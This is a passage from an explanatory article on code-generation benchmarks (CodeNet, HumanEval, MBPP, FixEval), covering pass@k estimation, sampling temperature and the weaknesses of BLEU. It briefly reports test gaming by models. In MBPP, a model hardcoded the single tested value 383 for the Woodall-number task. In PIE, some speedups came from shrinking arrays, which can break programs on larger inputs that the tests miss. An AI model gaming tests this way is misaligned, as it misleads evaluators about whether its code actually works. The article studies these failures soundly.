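The loop counter `i` and the string `s` both become `id`. If the hidden token is the argument of `strlen`, the model only has to predict that a name belongs there, whereas a programmer has to know which one. Four of the 18 tokens in this line are `id`, so a model that always guessed `id` would be right 22% of the time. Much of the rest is punctuation that C++'s grammar largely dictates.

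The model also receives the code on both sides of the gap and has trained on 100 other solutions to the same problem, unlike in CodeXGLUE's token prediction.

The 91.04% is therefore an exact-match score on an easy version of completion. The experiment never runs the completed program, and could not do so because the names have been merged.

### What a completion or repair benchmark would need

CodeNet has most of what a completion benchmark needs. Over 90% of its problems have a description, and the popular ones have thousands of accepted programs that could serve as reference solutions. Someone would still have to choose the programs and decide which part to remove and whether to give the model the description. Scoring by execution would also require far more tests than the samples, a sandbox with suitable compilers, and a way to handle problems with more than one right answer.

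Repair needs the same tests, along with pairs of programs like FixEval's, which the user, date and verdict fields make it possible to find.

For either task, training and test data should be split by problem. If they are split by submission, the model may have trained on hundreds of correct answers to a problem it is tested on. Removing near-duplicates doesn't prevent this, because two independent solutions can use the same method in different code.

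Extra work on the dataset would not make CodeNet's programs professional software. Puri and colleagues describe them as solutions to high-school and early college problems, and advise against the dataset for anyone who needs enterprise interfaces or advanced design patterns. Comments are often sparse and in a mixture of human languages. The programs average about 36 lines each, based on about 500 million lines in 14 million files. IBM Research illustrated the business value of such work with a car company's system of 3,500 Java files and more than a million lines, but the dataset contains nothing similar.

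### Later uses: contest training data and faster programs

DeepMind used CodeNet as part of the training data for AlphaCode. Its dataset, CodeContests, combines CodeNet with an older collection and new material from Codeforces. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, all the validation and test problems come from Codeforces and appeared online after the training data. CodeNet's problems were therefore used only for training.

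Shypula and colleagues used CodeNet to study how to make correct programs faster. They compared each person's accepted C++ programs for a problem and kept pairs in which the later program was more than 10% faster. The dataset, PIE ("performance-improving edits"), has 77,967 training pairs from 1,474 problems and 978 test pairs from 41 other problems.

CodeNet's recorded running times were too unreliable for this. In one case, the times for two identical programs differed by a factor of 2.44. Shypula and colleagues timed the programs again on a simulated processor, which gives the same result on every run. They also added tests from AlphaCode, which brought the median number of tests per problem in the test set to 104.

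Their best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with extra training, made programs 6.86 times as fast on average, counting the best of eight attempts, compared with 3.66 times for the human improvements in the test set. However, in 10 of 120 examples the researchers examined, the gain came from making arrays smaller. This could break the program on larger inputs, and even 104 tests may not catch it.

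Researchers were still using PIE in 2026. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a model only the slow programs and trains it to speed them up without changing their output. *MaxCode* (2026) points out that 978 test pairs from only 41 problems are a rather narrow test, and instead uses 100 programs sampled from across those problems.

### Translation between programming languages

IBM had hoped that CodeNet would become a benchmark for translation, and researchers who test models on it have most often tested translation. In *Lost in Translation*, Pan, Sankar and colleagues (2023) had seven models translate 200 CodeNet programs from each of five languages into the other four. GPT-4 succeeded on 82.0% of the CodeNet translations and on 61.5% of those from AVATAR, another collection of contest programs. StarCoder, an open code model, succeeded on 37.3% and 13.0% respectively.

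The CodeNet programs had one test each, while the AVATAR programs averaged more than twelve. Across all their datasets, Pan and colleagues found that translations failed more often where there were more tests per program. Harder programs may explain some of the difference, but a single test is clearly a lenient check. On two real software projects, GPT-4 translated 13.6% of the files in one and none in the other.

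By 2025, several researchers were looking for replacements for CodeNet. *Function-to-Style Guidance of LLMs for Code Translation* (2025) introduces a benchmark with 50 tests per program and problems from 2024, because CodeNet's latest data is from 2020. *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (2025) uses problems released after May 2023, because models are less likely to have seen them in training.

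CodeNet was still in use in 2026, when *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues) tested eight open models on it and two other datasets. The models first translated code, then tried to repair their own failed translations. A more flexible method of extracting the code from the explanations around it raised measured accuracy by about 53% in relative terms, with no change to the models.

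Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Source Code*, translated 300 CodeNet programs from C to Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. With up to three attempts at repair, GPT-5.2 reached a test pass rate of 98.6%. That leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher, and the study is mainly about the quality of the Rust code. When the model worked from an English description of the program's behaviour instead of the C code, it used about one-sixth as many "unsafe" blocks, in which Rust relaxes its memory checks. But the pass rate fell to 86%, or 95.3% if the researchers first tested and corrected the descriptions. Tadesse and colleagues note that CodeNet's self-contained programs largely lack features that matter when translating real C projects, such as data shared between functions and tasks that run at the same time.

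### Verdicts as rewards, programs as questions

In other work from 2026, Wu and colleagues used CodeNet for training by turning its verdicts into rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour answers that earn higher rewards. An accepted Python program earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 0.1, a program that ran out of time lost 0.5, a crash lost 0.6 and a compile error lost 1. Because the judges had already tested every program, they didn't have to run any code during training.

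In relative terms, the gain was largest on the hardest problems. On the competition-level part of APPS+, a version of APPS, the new training raised the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt from 1.42% to 2.67%. Ordinary fine-tuning on CodeNet left it at 1.38%. On the introductory part, the new training raised the score from 4.5% to 7.72%, less than the 9.21% that ordinary fine-tuning achieved. On a benchmark of simple Python problems, the new training did not improve the model's score of 64.4%, although it raised a smaller model's score from 36.2% to 39.4%.

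CodeNet's rejected programs also remain useful for repair. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a bug-fixing model on 22,000 examples from RunBugRun, a later benchmark of contest submissions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies how well models understand code. Its dataset pairs CodeNet's Python programs with automatically generated inputs and records what each program does with them. The right answer is whatever the program outputs, so the dataset avoids the shortage of tests and needs neither a judge's tests nor a correct program. It is split by problem, with every tenth problem reserved for evaluation.

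## July 2021: HumanEval, hand-written functions checked by unit tests

CodeNet consists of programs that people had already published, whereas OpenAI needed problems for HumanEval that its Codex models had not seen. Chen and colleagues had trained these models on public Python code from GitHub. Models descended from Codex power the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

### How OpenAI wrote the problems

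Engineers and researchers at OpenAI wrote the 164 problems, each with a signature, a docstring, a body that serves as the reference solution, and several unit tests. Chen and colleagues give an average of 7.7 tests per problem, while *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Multilingual Code Instruction Tuning* (2025) gives about 9.6, presumably because it counts them differently. The number varies a lot between problems. In OpenAI's data file, `filter_by_prefix` has two tests and `is_prime` has thirteen.

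Codex was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories, collected in May 2020. More than ten public repositories held solutions to Codeforces problems alone, so OpenAI wrote new problems for HumanEval. Chen and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee novelty, and many programmers had already written functions such as `is_prime`. According to the dataset card that accompanies OpenAI's files, HumanEval would probably end up in later training data once it was on GitHub.

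The problems range from trivial to fairly awkward. Codex-12B, the largest Codex model at 12 billion parameters, had a 0.9 chance of writing a correct function to add one to every number in a list. Its chance was 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for decoding text in which each group of three characters had been rotated.

### One problem from prompt to verdict

In Problem 12, the model must write a function called `longest`, which returns the longest string in a list. If several strings are equally long, the function should return the first, and if the list is empty, it should return `None`. The model receives the signature and a docstring that contains these rules and three worked examples, one of them the empty list.

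The model then writes the body one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler draws one. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the more likely one's probability rises to 0.999 at T = 0.2 and 0.85 at T = 0.8. Chen and colleagues also excluded the least likely tokens, which together account for 5% of the probability.

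Language models tend to keep writing after the function is finished. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, gave the model InCoder only the signature of a function named `mean`, and it also wrote functions for the variance and the standard deviation. To remove such extra code, OpenAI cuts the sample off at a stop sequence, which is a new line that starts at the left margin with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or a hash sign. Code inside a Python function is indented, so such a line means the function has ended.

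Next, the test program joins the pieces into one file and runs it, as a copy of OpenAI's code on Hugging Face shows:

```
prompt + completion + tests + "check(longest)"
```

The last line of the file calls the tests on the new function. The verdict is "passed" if the file runs to the end without an error, "timed out" if it exceeds the time limit, and "failed" otherwise. A test that gets the wrong value raises an error, which ends the run, so one wrong value fails the whole program.

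Chen and colleagues published eight Codex-12B samples for `longest`, drawn at a temperature of 0.8, and marked three of them correct. OpenAI's three tests use the empty list, the list x, y, z, and a list of six strings in which `zzzz` comes before the equally long `kkkk`. Running through the code by hand gives the reasons for the failures:

| Sample | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the maximum by length, or `None` if the list is empty | Passed |
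| 2 | Sorts by length and takes the last string | Returns `z` instead of `x` |
| 3 | Reads the first string without checking that there is one | Crashes on the empty list |
| 4 | Sorts alphabetically and takes the last string | Returns `z` instead of `x` |
| 5 | Lists all the lengths and finds the first place where the maximum occurs | Passed |
| 6 | Does the same as sample 1 in separate steps | Passed |
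| 7 | Calculates the greatest length before checking for an empty list | Crashes on the empty list |
| 8 | Checks whether the list is `None`, not whether it is empty | Crashes on the empty list |

Three samples crash on a case that the docstring describes and gives an example of. Sample 4 ignores length and would have passed without the second test, because `zzzz` comes last alphabetically. Researchers later added many more tests to HumanEval to catch programs that pass by this kind of luck.

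### Running code that nobody has read

Generated code can do damage by mistake or because the model has learned from malicious code, which GitHub is known to contain. OpenAI therefore ran the code in a sandbox built on gVisor, which gives a program emulated system resources instead of access to the host machine's. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

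The public release does not include this sandbox. In *human eval*, the repository with the test program, OpenAI deliberately disabled the line that executes the generated code so that users have to read a warning before enabling it. The code starts a separate process for each sample and turns off functions for deleting files, killing other processes and the like. The copy on Hugging Face includes a comment that this is "NOT a security sandbox".

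### Estimating pass@k

Codex gave a correct answer for `longest` in some samples and not in others, so a score has to come with the number of attempts allowed. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes every test, averaged over the problems. Chen and colleagues credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any passed.

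Suppose that a single sample for some problem passes with probability p. All k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the quantity to estimate is

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Because p is unknown, the score has to be estimated from samples. Drawing k samples and checking whether any of them passes gives either 0 or 1 for each problem, a result that depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, n, and count how many pass, c. In their experiments, n was 200 and k was at most 100.

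There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n samples, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) consist entirely of failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

```
estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

If fewer than k samples failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

Suppose OpenAI had drawn two more samples for `longest` and both had failed, so that n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five samples, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain no passing sample. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

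Putting the observed pass rate, 3/10, into the first formula gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. This is equivalent to drawing five samples from the pool of ten with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once, whereas five real attempts would each produce a new sample.

One example can't show which estimate is better because the true p is unknown, so this smaller case uses a known p. Let p = 0.5 and n = k = 2. The true pass@2 is then 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

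| Samples that pass | Probability | Shortcut | OpenAI's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The shortcut's result is too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. The gap shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory using the shortcut could improve its score just by drawing more samples. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k.

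OpenAI's estimator has no such bias. Every group of k samples is itself a fair trial of k attempts, with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k of containing a success, and averaging over all the groups leaves that expected value unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove it algebraically by taking the expected value of the share of groups without a success. The number of passing samples is i with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), and i runs from 0 to n − k:

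```
Σ  C(n−i, k) / C(n, k) × C(n, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i)
   = Σ  C(n−k, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−i)
   = (1−p)^k × Σ  C(n−k, i) p^i (1−p)^(n−k−i)
   = (1−p)^k
```

The first step uses the identity C(n, i) × C(n−i, k) = C(n, k) × C(n−k, i). The last sum equals 1 because it adds the probabilities of every possible outcome of n − k attempts. The binomial coefficients can be very large (C(200, 100) has 59 digits), so OpenAI's code simplifies the fraction and multiplies it out term by term.

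The proof requires the samples to be independent draws from the same model on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using n for the number of tests run on a single program. Those tests are not separate attempts at the problem, so the formula's result is meaningless.

Most papers now report only pass@1, for which the estimator reduces to c/n, but *PythonSaga* (2024) points out that they still use different values of n. StarCoder's developers used 200 samples for open models and 20 for models they accessed through a paid API. This difference probably does little harm, since Cassano and colleagues found that pass@1 stabilizes at around 20 samples. The number of samples matters more for larger k, and OpenAI's program does not estimate pass@k from fewer than k samples.

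### Who checks the k answers?

A high pass@100 is useful to someone who can recognise the one good program among a hundred. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best sample. A programmer using autocomplete has no such oracle and wants to see only one suggestion.

They therefore also tested ways of choosing a sample without the tests. The best was to take the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, a measure of how probable the sample is under the model, adjusted for length. With Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, choosing from 100 samples this way solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% for the oracle, which chooses using the tests. This was about a sixth of the possible gain over a single sample. Using the total log-probability instead of the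 average could be slightly worse than choosing at random, presumably because the total favours short programs.

Even a few tests help a lot in choosing among samples. Problems in APPS come with three worked examples, which anyone attempting the problem can see. Codex-12B solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with one sample. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 samples and submitted one that passed the three examples, it solved 22.8%, more than its unfiltered pass@100 of 20.2%. pass@k is therefore a reasonable forecast for a user who has decent tests and the compute to run them, but it greatly overstates the success of a user who has to read every program.

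Later work distinguishes generating a correct solution from selecting one. *Verification Trap* (2026) records separately whether any of 64 samples is correct and whether the selection method picks a correct one. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) tests agents on reproducing research code. In its tests, letting a model choose among its own five attempts improved results somewhat, but they remained well below pass@5.

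### Why the best temperature rises with k

Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A month later, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) at Google reported the same pattern in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Low temperatures worked best for a single attempt, but higher ones did better by ten attempts.

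Chen and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since a higher temperature produces more varied programs and pass@k requires only one success among the k samples. That explanation is correct but incomplete. For any one problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p, the probability that a single sample passes, so the temperature with the highest p is best for every k. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) and *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) both make this point.

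The best temperature moves because a benchmark contains problems of different difficulty. Take one easy and one hard problem, with made-up probabilities:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, one sample | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hard problem, one sample | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Average pass@100 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

With one attempt, the easy problem decides the result and the low temperature is better. With 100 attempts, the model solves the easy problem at either temperature, so only the hard one matters. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* proves that if a higher temperature helps the harder problems proportionally more, then, under some further conditions on the shape of the curve, the best temperature never falls as k grows.

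For the same reason, a benchmark's average pass@1 doesn't determine its pass@100. If each Codex-12B attempt had a 28.8% chance of success on every HumanEval problem, ten attempts would solve about 97% of them. The model solved 46.8% with ten attempts because its chance was high on some problems and close to zero on others.

### The results of 2021

GPT-3 had no special training on code and solved none of the problems. Codex-12B solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples. These figures come from the summary of Chen and colleagues' paper. Their detailed results, some of which appear here as percentages of problems solved, put the second figure at 72.3%:

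| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine, a commercial autocomplete tool | not given | 2.6 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4 | 11.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| Codex-300M | 0.3 billion | 13.2 | 20.4 | 36.3 |
| Codex-12B | 12 billion | 28.8 | 46.8 | 72.3 |

The summary also gives GPT-J 11.4% instead of 11.6%. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were open models whose training text included about 8% code from GitHub. Codex-300M matched GPT-J with a twentieth of the parameters, so training on code helped a great deal. Starting from GPT-3's knowledge of ordinary language made training faster but did not improve Codex's final performance.

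Most of the Python on GitHub doesn't look much like HumanEval, because it includes classes, configuration files and scripts. Chen and colleagues therefore trained Codex further on standalone functions with descriptions, and called the result Codex-S. They took about 10,000 problems from contest and interview-practice sites and about 40,000 from open-source projects, where they recorded each function's inputs and outputs while the project's own tests ran. They then had Codex-12B try each problem 100 times and discarded any it never solved, because they judged these to be ambiguous or too hard.

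Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples. Across model sizes, the extra training added an average of 6.5 percentage points to pass@1 and 15.1 to pass@100. Some of this gain probably came from learning HumanEval's format rather than from better programming in general, since the training problems had the same layout.

Chen and colleagues also used HumanEval to test how buggy code in the prompt affects Codex. They put three solved problems before each task, with solutions that were either correct or subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing Codex to write correct code helped only a little.

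In 2021, Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory computer science course to solve more of the problems than Codex-12B. By 2022, Cassano and colleagues had measured a score of 45.9% for a newer Codex model, and leading models have since come close to 100%.

### BLEU scores of right and wrong programs

HumanEval has both tests and reference solutions, which allowed Chen and colleagues to check whether BLEU could have replaced the tests. They sampled solutions from Codex-12B at a temperature of 0.8 and calculated each sample's BLEU score against the reference solution. Then, for each problem, they compared the score distributions of the samples that passed and those that failed.

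Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of working and broken programs for four randomly chosen problems. The two distributions overlapped considerably, and no cut-off score would have cleanly separated them. Many programs that failed a test, and so definitely behaved differently from the reference solution, scored higher than correct ones. The researchers concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean more working programs.

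The samples for `longest` show how this happens. The reference solution checks for an empty list, finds the greatest length, then loops through the strings until it reaches one of that length. With the usual BLEU formula, sample 2 scores about 0.15 although it is wrong, while samples 6 and 1, which are right, score about 0.12 and zero. Samples 2 and 6 start with the same six tokens as the reference, but sample 2 is longer and gets a smaller brevity penalty. Sample 1 puts everything on one line and shares no run of three tokens with the reference.

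The experiment compares programs written for the same problem, so it doesn't prove that BLEU would rank whole models wrongly. Chen and colleagues also don't quantify the overlap. But BLEU had already ranked models wrongly on APPS, and Austin and colleagues found little correlation between BLEU and the share of working samples on a third set of problems. These results make a strong case against using BLEU to decide which model writes better programs.

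Text comparison is still used, but in a smaller role. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses HumanEval's pass@k as its main measure but also tracks CodeBLEU during training, because pass@1 is hard to interpret while a model still fails most problems. It never uses CodeBLEU to choose between models.

### MBPP and versions in other languages

The third set of problems was MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which Austin and colleagues released in August 2021. Paid contributors with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 short tasks, each with a description (usually one sentence), a solution and three tests. Austin and colleagues later checked and edited 426 of the tasks by hand because some descriptions were vague. On 100 tasks tested in both versions, the edits raised their largest model's score from 63% to 79%, so a good part of the original failures came from flaws in the tasks.

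MBPP differs from HumanEval mainly in that its prompts include all three of a task's tests. A model occasionally exploited them. One task asks whether a number is a Woodall number, a member of the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on. The only Woodall number in the tests is 383, and the model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else. Such cases were rare, and removing two of the three tests from the prompt reduced the number of solved problems by only three out of 500. Still, Cassano and colleagues preferred HumanEval's hidden tests and removed the tests from MBPP's prompts for their own work.

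MultiPL-E translates both benchmarks into 18 other programming languages. It needs only a small translator for each language, because it converts the function's signature, description and tests but not its body, which the model has to write. It also adapts the description's vocabulary, so a Python "dictionary" becomes a "hash" in Perl. The newer Codex model did about as well in JavaScript, C++, Scala and TypeScript as in Python. *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024) also describes Multilingual HumanEval, which covers 12 languages.

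### What the format leaves out

Most HumanEval tasks contain no existing code beyond the signature. Cassano and colleagues found only three prompts that supply a helper function, one of which is `make_palindrome`, which comes with `is_palindrome`. In a real project, a programmer has to find out which functions exist, where they are, and how the new code should fit in with them. Chen and colleagues observed that Codex could call functions and variables that were undefined or outside the scope of the codebase, but a model has little opportunity to make that mistake when it writes isolated functions. HumanEval also doesn't test whether a model can use a project's libraries or change code without breaking something else.

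The requirements are also unusually clear. Each HumanEval docstring specifies one function, generally with examples. A model has no way to request clarification, but it is rarely necessary. Chen and colleagues point out that a broader requirement has many more possible designs, and the programmer must first break it into smaller specifications. They expected models to struggle with such requirements.

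Codex-12B struggled to follow several instructions at once, even when each was clear. Chen and colleagues tested this with artificial tasks that chained simple instructions, such as converting a text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional instruction cut the model's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. They remark that a person who can carry out two such steps can carry out any number. HumanEval's short docstrings would not have shown the full extent of this weakness.

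Passing the tests also doesn't show whether the code is readable or secure, or how fast it is beyond finishing within the time limit. HumanEval only tests completion at the end of a text, whereas a later variant tests infilling.

### The case for a small benchmark

Leaving out the project also makes HumanEval practical to run, because there are no libraries to install and no build to repair. In the full run shown in OpenAI's instructions, testing 200 samples for each of the 164 problems, or 32,800 programs, takes about 16 minutes. Generating the samples takes more computation, but a researcher who only wants pass@1 can use far fewer.

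The narrow task makes failures easier to interpret. When a model fails a task that depends on ten files, the cause may be a misread request, a missed file or bad code. The prompt for `longest` contains the whole specification, so a failure there means the generated function is wrong. A reader can go through the problem, the sample and the tests in a minute or two and see why.

Other groups could also reproduce the scores. Cassano and colleagues obtained exactly the published result for InCoder, and 19.2% instead of 18.3% for another model, CodeGen, despite slightly changing the prompts. But each of the 164 problems counts for 0.6 percentage points, and if the problems are treated as a sample of all the similar ones OpenAI might have written, a score near 50% has a standard error of about four points. Small changes to the prompt can matter too. In the translated versions, switching from single-line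 to multi-line comments raised Codex's score by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 in PHP. Differences of this size hardly mattered in 2021, when the best model scored more than twice as high as its nearest outside competitor.

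## June 2022: FixEval, rejected programs paired with accepted ones

FixEval turns CodeNet's rejected programs into repair tasks and adds the thorough tests that CodeNet lacks. The model receives no description of the problem, unlike in HumanEval. Haque and colleagues also wanted to find out whether text-based scores can be used to distinguish good repair models from bad ones.

### From submissions to pairs

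Haque and colleagues built the dataset in five steps:

1. They grouped CodeNet's submissions by user and problem and sorted each group by date. The result is a submission path, such as Wrong Answer, Wrong Answer, Time Limit Exceeded, Accepted.
2. They paired every rejected program in a path with the accepted one. A path of n submissions gives n − 1 pairs, so this one gives three, all with the same reference solution.
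3. They removed near-duplicates by Jaccard similarity, the measure of shared tokens that CodeNet's developers had used.
4. They put about 80% of the problems into a training set and 10% each into a validation set and a test set. All the pairs for a problem went into the same set, and each set had a similar mix of difficulty.
5. They attached AtCoder's own tests to every validation and test problem.

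| | Problems | Pairs | Pairs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, training | 2,160 | 156,000 | 72 |
| Java, validation | 279 | 44,000 | 158 |
| Java, test | 279 | 45,000 | 161 |
| Python, training | 1,951 | 567,000 | 291 |
| Python, validation | 244 | 301,000 | 1,234 |
| Python, test | 244 | 243,000 | 996 |

The problems in the validation and test sets have far more pairs each, probably because only AtCoder problems with published tests qualified, and contestants submitted more programs for those. The programs average 331 tokens in Java and 236 in Python, whereas those in Bugs2Fix have at most 100.

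The totals, 2,718 Java problems and 2,439 Python problems, don't match the paper's introduction, which mentions 700 problems and more than 40,000 tests. The project's repository, *Official Code for FixEval*, explains at least part of the gap. It guarantees tests only for the 558 Java and 488 Python problems in the validation and test sets. Many of these problems probably appear in both languages, and an overlap of 346 would leave exactly 700 different ones. So 700 is most likely the number of problems with tests, though this isn't confirmed in the repository. The figure of 40,000 tests is still unexplained. It would mean about 57 tests per problem, but the averages are 24 in the validation set and 25 in the test set.

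### Biscuits and a roller coaster

In one of the paper's examples, a machine makes B biscuits every A seconds, and the program has to print how many biscuits the machine has made by T + 0.5 seconds after the start. The inputs A, B and T are whole numbers from 1 to 20. The answer is T divided by A, rounded down, times B. If A is 3, B is 5 and T is 7, the machine finishes two batches and makes 10 biscuits.

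The rejected Java program fails to compile because its last line runs two statements together:

```java
int S = T/A System.out.println(s*b);
```

The accepted version separates them:

```java
int S = T/A;
System.out.println(s*b);
```

As printed, this program would not compile either. Java is case-sensitive, and the program has variables called `S` and `B` but none called `s` or `b`. AtCoder accepted the original, so the mistake was presumably introduced when the figure was prepared. Another of the paper's examples has the same kind of mistake, but there it is the bug that the model has to repair.

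Haque and colleagues also give a Python example that counts how many friends may ride a roller coaster if riders must be at least K centimetres tall. The rejected program counts heights with `> K` and the accepted one with `>= K`, so their outputs differ only if someone is exactly K centimetres tall. Without the problem statement, nothing in the rejected program looks wrong, because it would be correct if riders had to be taller than K.

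### Attaching AtCoder's tests

AtCoder shares its judging tests in a public folder. Haque and colleagues matched the contest names and numbers in CodeNet's records with those in the folder (ABC125, for example, is AtCoder Beginner Contest 125) and collected the input and output files for each problem. The problem setters wrote these tests, some of them to push a program towards its time or memory limit, so a repaired program has to be efficient as well as correct. Haque and colleagues call FixEval "context-aware" because of this requirement, not because of what the model gets to see.

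AtCoder accepts small rounding errors in decimal answers, and the permitted size depends on the problem. FixEval applies the most common tolerance, 10^(−8), to every problem. If AtCoder allows an error of 10^(−6) on some problem, FixEval rejects a program whose answer is off by 10^(−7), even though AtCoder accepts it. Where AtCoder's limit is stricter than 10^(−8), FixEval could accept a program that AtCoder would reject.

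Haque and colleagues also removed problems with many valid outputs, such as those that ask for any arrangement meeting certain conditions. This was reasonable because each would have needed its own checker, but it means FixEval doesn't cover that type of problem.

### Credit for partly working programs

Under pass@k, a program that passes 24 of 25 tests counts the same as one that doesn't compile. FixEval therefore has another score as well, the test case average or TCA@k, which Haque and colleagues took from Hendrycks and colleagues' work on APPS. It is the average share of tests passed by the first k programs the model generates:

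```
TCA@k = 1/|P| × Σ_p [ 1/k × Σ_i ( t_(p,i) / |C_p| ) ]
```

P is the set of problems, p is one of them, and i runs from 1 to k. C_p is the set of tests for p, and t_(p,i) is the number of those tests that the i-th program passes.

Suppose the roller-coaster problem had five tests, two of which include a friend who is exactly K centimetres tall. A model generates three programs. The first still has `>` and passes three tests, the second has `>=` and passes all five, and the third crashes every time. With n = 3 and one success, the two scores are:

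| k | TCA@k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

TCA@k averages over every program, so an additional bad program lowers it, whereas pass@k never falls as k grows because one success is enough. TCA@k also depends on the order of the programs, while pass@k does not.

OpenAI's pass@k estimator doesn't quite fit FixEval, because it assumes independent random samples. Haque and colleagues instead generated ten programs for each faulty one by beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs and ranks them. The pass@10 score is still easy to interpret as the share of cases in which at least one of the ten programs works. But pass@1, if they applied the formula as written, is the average success rate of all ten programs, which probably understates how often the model's top-ranked suggestion works.

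### The unchanged program wins on BLEU

Haque and colleagues tested two language models, PLBART and CodeT5. Both had already learned to restore code with missing pieces, and CodeT5 had also learned to recognise which tokens are names. The researchers trained two versions of each model further on FixEval's pairs. One version received only the faulty program as input, and the other also received the judge's verdict. A baseline called Naive Copy returned the faulty program unchanged.

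FixEval calculates the text-based scores on the whole test set. Running the code would have taken much more computation, about 11 million runs per model for Java alone (ten outputs for each of 45,000 pairs, with 25 tests per output). FixEval therefore runs the code on a sample of two pairs per problem, or about 500 pairs per language, with roughly the same mix of verdicts as the full test set. All the scores in the table except BLEU are percentages.

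| Method | BLEU | Exact match | Compiles | pass@1 | pass@10 | TCA@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Java** | | | | | | |
| Naive Copy | 80.28 | 0.0 | 89.93 | 0.0 | – | 37.95 |
| PLBART | 58.49 | 0.45 | 31.36 | 7.51 | 24.14 | 39.89 |
| PLBART with verdict | 59.84 | 1.46 | 33.04 | 8.43 | 27.17 | 43.87 |
| CodeT5 | 62.31 | 2.96 | 63.03 | 8.65 | 24.44 | 41.00 |
| CodeT5 with verdict | 62.54 | 2.45 | 64.23 | 10.94 | 27.96 | 44.99 |
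| **Python** | | | | | | |
| Naive Copy | 68.55 | 0.0 | 96.56 | 0.0 | – | 41.55 |
| PLBART | 61.89 | 2.32 | 91.16 | 6.15 | 19.98 | 49.81 |
| PLBART with verdict | 62.25 | 2.46 | 92.21 | 7.01 | 21.91 | 48.05 |
| CodeT5 | 64.92 | 2.74 | 92.80 | 6.86 | 20.51 | 50.20 |
| CodeT5 with verdict | 64.67 | 2.97 | 92.70 | 7.32 | 22.63 | 48.75 |

Naive Copy, which returns the faulty Java program unchanged and so repairs nothing, has a BLEU score 18 points above CodeT5's. It also scores higher on CodeBLEU, by 75.43 to 63.37, and on the separate measures of syntax and data flow. The same thing had happened on Bugs2Fix, but nobody could run the programs in that benchmark. On FixEval, running the tests shows that CodeT5 does repair some programs, while the text-based scores don't measure whether a program works.

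CodeT5 scores higher than PLBART on both BLEU and pass@1, in both languages, with and without the verdict, so BLEU ranks the two trained models correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that BLEU is always misleading, but BLEU is a poor measure of repair because it favours unchanged code.

The copy baseline is just as useful for interpreting TCA, and any report of TCA on a repair benchmark should include it. A faulty Java program already passes 38% of its tests on average, so CodeT5's 41% without the verdict is an improvement of only three points. For larger k, the models fall below the baseline. CodeT5's TCA@10 on Java is 32.90% even with the verdict, so its ten suggestions pass fewer tests on average than the faulty program did. Naive Copy has the worst TCA only when the top-ranked suggestion is scored alone or, for Java with the verdict, when the top three are scored, although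 Haque and colleagues write that it does worst on both execution-based scores.

CodeT5 often breaks Java code that was fine. About 90% of the faulty programs compile, but only 63% of its repaired versions do.

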